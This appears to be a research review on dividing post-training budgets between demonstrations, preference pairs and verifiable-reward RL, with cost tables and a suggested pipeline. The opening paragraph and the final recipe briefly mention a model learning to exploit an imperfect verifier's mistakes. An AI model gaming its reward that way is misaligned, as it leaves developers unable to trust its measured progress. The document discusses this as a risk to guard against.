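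In the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues and Setlur and colleagues, larger datasets also gave the verifier more labels. The widening gaps they found are therefore evidence only about verifiers that improve with more data. With a fixed, imperfect verifier, the gap could stop growing or reverse once the model learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

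## Dividing a budget between demonstrations and rewards

Even an accurate verifier is not worth buying if spending the same money on demonstrations would improve the model more. Most experiments give each method the same number of items, but a developer has a budget to spend and can divide it between the two. The evidence favours buying a modest number of demonstrations first and then spending a larger share on rewards, unless the budget is very small or a strong teacher is available.

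### Demonstrations and preference pairs

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) divides budgets of 100 to 20,000 training examples between demonstrations for SFT and preference pairs for DPO. It tests five splits, from all demonstrations to all pairs, on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Below about 1,000 examples, putting the whole budget into supervised fine-tuning (SFT) worked best. With larger budgets, mixtures did better, usually with more pairs than demonstrations. A good split could do as well as a worse one with several times as much data. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters.

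This crossing point is between demonstrations and preference pairs, which are not correctness checks. For the mathematics pairs, GPT-4o scored solutions from 1 to 5 on both correctness and format. A correct solution in an imperfect format scored 4, and a wrong one in the right format scored 3. A pair could therefore contain two correct solutions, or two wrong ones, and teach the model only about format. The researchers also discarded wrong answers from the mathematics demonstrations, so SFT benefited from a checker too.

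The mathematics results were less favourable to preference pairs. Even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone, and DPO applied directly to the base model achieved little. Moving as little as a tenth of the budget to SFT raised accuracy on tests like GSM8K by 15–20%. The paper illustrates this with a question about boots that cost $5 more than two pairs of heels, which cost $33 and $66:

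| Training of the Llama model | Response |
|---|---|
| None | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | $94, with clear steps but the $5 subtracted |
| 10,000 preference pairs | The same line over and over |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | $104, which is correct |

DPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and the base model often answered without showing any steps. Weakening the penalty helped slightly. RLVR instead requires some attempts to succeed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero met this requirement without demonstrations, so DPO's failure here doesn't show that RLVR always needs SFT first.

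### How precise the split has to be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, looked for the range of splits that do nearly as well as the best one. If r is the share of the budget spent on SFT and P(r) is the resulting score, the near-best band is

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\}$$

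where ε is the tolerance. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on the same four kinds of task, with SFT followed by DPO or GRPO. At a 10% tolerance, the band covered 55–75% of the possible range on most tasks for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

This tolerance is generous. If the best split scores 80%, the band includes any split that scores at least 72%, and eight points is more than the gap between SFT and RLVR in many experiments. When the band is wide, a developer is unlikely to choose a very bad split, but the choice can still matter.

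Bands found on small models usually apply to larger ones. Wang and colleagues recommend trying five splits on the smallest model in a family, with the full intended number of examples, and using the midpoint of its band for the large model. In tests on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, this met a 5% tolerance in 94.3% of cases. An even split is riskier. For helpfulness on Llama, it met that tolerance in only 20% of cases, compared with 95% for splits taken from the smallest model. The five small runs cost about $2 in GPU time, the same as one run on the 8-billion-parameter model.

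Bands also tended to widen with model size, partly because of how they are defined. A larger model has a higher best score, so a margin of 10% of that score is more points. When Wang and colleagues instead used a fixed margin in points for Llama on mathematics, only one split was near-best at 8 billion parameters.

Most of the experiments used DPO. GRPO runs covered only the Llama models, and each prompt counted as one item even though the model attempted it four times. The five splits were coarse, although using nine gave similar results on two tasks. The main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000, where the scores were noisy. Every run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. This could in principle favour rewards, since Morris and colleagues found that performance fell more with SFT than with reinforcement learning when very few parameters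 were trainable.

### What one example costs

Both studies count only the cost of producing data. The figures they give explain why:

| Item | Cost per example |
|---|---|
| Demonstration written by a person | $0.50–$1.00 |
| Preference judgement by a person | $0.67 |
| Grade-school solution from GPT-4o | $0.0023 |
| Preference judgement from GPT-4o | $0.0011 |
| SFT on an 8-billion-parameter model | about $0.0002 |
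| DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model | $0.0003 |

The human prices come from studies published in 2021 and 2024, and the GPT-4o prices date from February 2025. The SFT figure is $1.75 for an hour of GPU time divided by 10,000 examples. (Raghavendra and colleagues give $0.00001, which doesn't match their own inputs.)

At these prices, training costs much less than human annotation, but the margin is smaller for synthetic data. When Wang and colleagues measured the budget in GPU time instead, DPO used two to three times as much as SFT. For mathematics on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the band of near-best splits then shrank to a single split, even at a 10% tolerance. RLVR needs even more GPU time, because the model has to write many long attempts at each problem. Advice based on annotation costs therefore applies much better to DPO than to RLVR.

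### Why SFT usually comes first

The usual order is SFT, then optionally DPO, then RLVR, as in Tulu 3. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) shows the main reason with a simple mathematical model. A learner makes T decisions in a row. SFT corrects each decision separately, while reinforcement learning gives a reward only if all of them are right. If each decision is right with probability P, the chance of a reward is P to the power T.

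| Correct on each decision | Chance of a reward, 6 decisions | Chance of a reward, 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.0001% |
| 70% | 12% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 53% | 12% |

If brief SFT raises P from 50% to 70%, rewards become about eight times as common on the short task and more than 800 times as common on the long one. Without SFT, learning starts with a long plateau. Patel and colleagues saw SFT shorten this plateau when they trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on GSM8K. Their mathematical model also favours reinforcement learning when labels are noisy, partly because it assumes errors in the demonstrations but none in the reward.

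*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) uses about 46,000 mathematics problems with traces from R1 to compare SFT followed by 500 steps of GRPO with methods that mix demonstrations and rewards in a single stage. Jiang and colleagues describe many such methods in their survey.

| Base model | SFT only | SFT, then GRPO | Best mixed method |
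|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.2% | 57.0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 43.7% | 21.5% |

The separate stages helped Llama most. After SFT, Llama began GRPO with a training reward of about 60%, while with the mixed methods it started near zero and improved slowly. The table doesn't include GRPO alone, so it doesn't show how much worse GRPO would have done without SFT.

The study also found two bugs in widely used SFT software, so some published results may make SFT look worse than it is. Together, the bugs lowered one Qwen model's average from 54.0% to 48.3%, a drop as large as many reported differences between SFT and reinforcement learning. The more serious bug entered the DeepSpeed library in September 2024 and affected runs that used a particular memory-saving setting.

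### When more SFT makes the final model worse

The best model after SFT isn't always the best one to train further with reinforcement learning. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calls the benefit of SFT before reinforcement learning conditional. The most detailed evidence comes from *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), in which Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

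| Change to SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-12B, more passes over the same data | Rises for up to 4 passes | Stops rising after 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, more passes over the same data | Well above the base model | Falls |
| Only short examples | Rises faster | Often lower than with varied lengths |
| Half the examples, seen twice instead of once | Usually higher | Usually higher |

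RLVR needs a model that still tries different approaches. Cobbe and colleagues found that too many training passes over the same solutions reduce this variety, but the last row shows that a single pass can be not enough.

The effect of new demonstrations depended on the base model. As Kang and colleagues added SFT examples, Mistral's accuracy rose both before and after RLVR. Qwen3's accuracy rose before RLVR but stayed about the same after it, perhaps because its pre-training had already covered much of what the demonstrations contained.

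For Llama-3-8B, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after RLVR. Loss on held-out worked solutions, which rises when a model overfits, was a better predictor, and so was pass@k with a large k. Developers can measure both before they start reinforcement learning.

In Patel and colleagues' mathematical model, by contrast, longer SFT always improved the final result. The model's learner makes one fixed decision for each input, so longer SFT can't reduce the variety of its outputs. The experiments with real language models are better evidence here.

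Overtraining also harms performance on unfamiliar problems. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to predict the effects of genetic variants. Accuracy on familiar biological pathways rose from 68% after one pass to about 90% after 16. On new pathways, it peaked at around 73% after two to four passes and fell back to 68% after 32. Reinforcement learning after SFT added about five points on new pathways. Across their tasks, brief SFT with a larger share of the budget for reinforcement learning gave the best compromise between familiar and unfamiliar cases.

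### Using compute in place of more problems

RLVR can reuse a checked answer for any number of new attempts, so *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) treats rollouts as the main use of compute when the set of problems is fixed. The number of rollouts is the number of problems per step, times the attempts per problem, times the number of steps.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested the effect of reusing problems by varying the number of distinct problems while keeping the total number of presentations fixed. Using each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to test accuracy, but using each 100 times led to overfitting. On this evidence, 2,000 problems used 25 times each should work about as well as 50,000 used once.

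Demonstrations seem to tolerate much less repetition, at least before RLVR, since the damage in Kang and colleagues' experiments began after a few passes. RLVR therefore looks very data-efficient on a graph that measures data by the number of problems. But the 2,000 problems in the example need as many rollouts as the 50,000 would, so using fewer problems reduces the number of questions and answers needed but not the compute.

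Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied what extra compute buys when training returns repeatedly to the same set of about 52,000 mathematics problems. The pass rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. With a start of 30%, a ceiling of 61%, a steepness of 2 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours, the formula gives these results:

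| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45.5% |
| 4,000 | 54.8% |
| 8,000 | 59.2% |
| 16,000 | 60.5% |

The gain per doubling falls from more than nine points for the first to just over one for the last. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run and predicted the rest accurately. A developer can therefore use a partial run to estimate whether more compute is worth buying, although a curve fitted too early is less reliable.

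The ceiling depends on the model and how it is trained, not only on the problems. More precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and a larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at larger ones. A comparison between SFT and RLVR can therefore depend on how well the researchers implemented RLVR and when they stopped training.

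Tan and colleagues instead fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data or compute cuts the error rate by the same proportion. Its only ceiling is perfect accuracy. The two results may describe different parts of the same curve, since a power law can fit the rising part of an S-curve well. Khatri and colleagues' curve seems safer for planning a long run because they tested it on much longer runs.

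Reinforcement learning also competes with pre-training for compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% of total compute for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, only 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Results from the small models may not apply to a model of that size. In Patel and colleagues' analysis, the best share does not consistently rise or fall as the budget grows.

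### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $10,000 and plenty of questions without answers. A written solution costs $20, a teacher's trace costs $0.05, and a checked reference answer costs $1. Each rollout costs $0.002, including the checking and the training update. These prices are invented to illustrate how the choices interact.

| Purchase | Cost per problem | What $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
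| Written solutions | $20 | 500 demonstrations |
| Teacher traces | $0.05 | 200,000 demonstrations |
| Checked answers, 16 rollouts each | $1.03 | 9,700 problems and 155,000 rollouts |
| Checked answers, 400 rollouts each | $1.80 | 5,600 problems and 2.2 million rollouts |

The last row allows 25 passes with 16 attempts per pass. It has 14 times as many rollouts as the row above but about 40% fewer problems. That is usually a good tradeoff if repetition works as well as Tan and colleagues found.

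Running SFT first is cheap when a teacher model writes the demonstrations. Spending $500 on 10,000 traces leaves enough for about 5,300 problems with 400 rollouts each, 5% fewer than without SFT. If people have to write the demonstrations, 100 demonstrations cost $2,000 and reduce the number of problems by a fifth.

The cost of a correct rollout also depends on the base model's success rate. At a rate of 10%, a correct rollout costs $0.02 on average, less than a trace. At 1% it costs $0.20, four times as much as a trace. It becomes as expensive as a written solution only when the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. These comparisons are rough because the model doesn't learn the same amount from a trace, a written solution and a correct rollout. But they suggest buying solutions for problems the model almost never solves and rollouts for the others.

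*CoScale-RL* (2026) collects more solutions for problems the model can't solve. Once the model begins to solve a problem, the method increases the number of rollouts instead.

### Choosing a pipeline

The choice depends mainly on whether there is a reliable checker, whether there is a stronger teacher, whether the base model sometimes succeeds, and how many problems are available. No study has tested a complete procedure, but the evidence supports something like this:

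1. Sample the base model at least 16 times on a few hundred problems, using a good prompt. Separate the problems it sometimes solves from those it never solves.
2. If there is a stronger teacher, start with SFT on its traces, and stop before pass@k begins to fall. If the goal is a smaller model about as good as the teacher, continue with on-policy distillation where the teacher's token probabilities are available. This can be enough without a checker.
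3. If there is no teacher and the model rarely succeeds, buy written solutions to some of the problems it fails. If it already succeeds fairly often, keep this stage very short or skip it.
4. If there is a reliable checker and the goal is to go beyond the available demonstrations, spend most of what remains on RLVR. Use problems the model solves sometimes, and reuse them up to about 25 times before paying for many more.
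5. If the checker makes errors that the model could learn to exploit, repair it before buying more rollouts. If there is no checker but the reference answers are short, use a checker-free reward. For long or open-ended answers, better demonstrations are usually the safer purchase.

The number of problems matters most when both demonstrations and a checker are available. With fewer than about 1,000, demonstrations are a sensible default, though a well-prepared base model can gain a lot from RLVR on a handful of problems. With tens of thousands, the evidence conflicts, since Yu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues found opposite trends. A few runs on a small model from the same family can help with the choice and use fewer resources than a wrong guess would waste, although Wang and colleagues tested this approach mostly with DPO.

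DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B show how having a teacher model affects the split between demonstrations and rewards. DeepSeek trained R1 on a small set of demonstrations and then relied mainly on reinforcement learning. This approach suits a developer with good checkers, a base model that sometimes succeeds, and little to imitate.

Alibaba had checkers too, but it also had larger models that could teach the 8-billion-parameter one. On-policy distillation from those models was a better option than reinforcement learning for the second stage, because it took less compute and produced a more accurate model.
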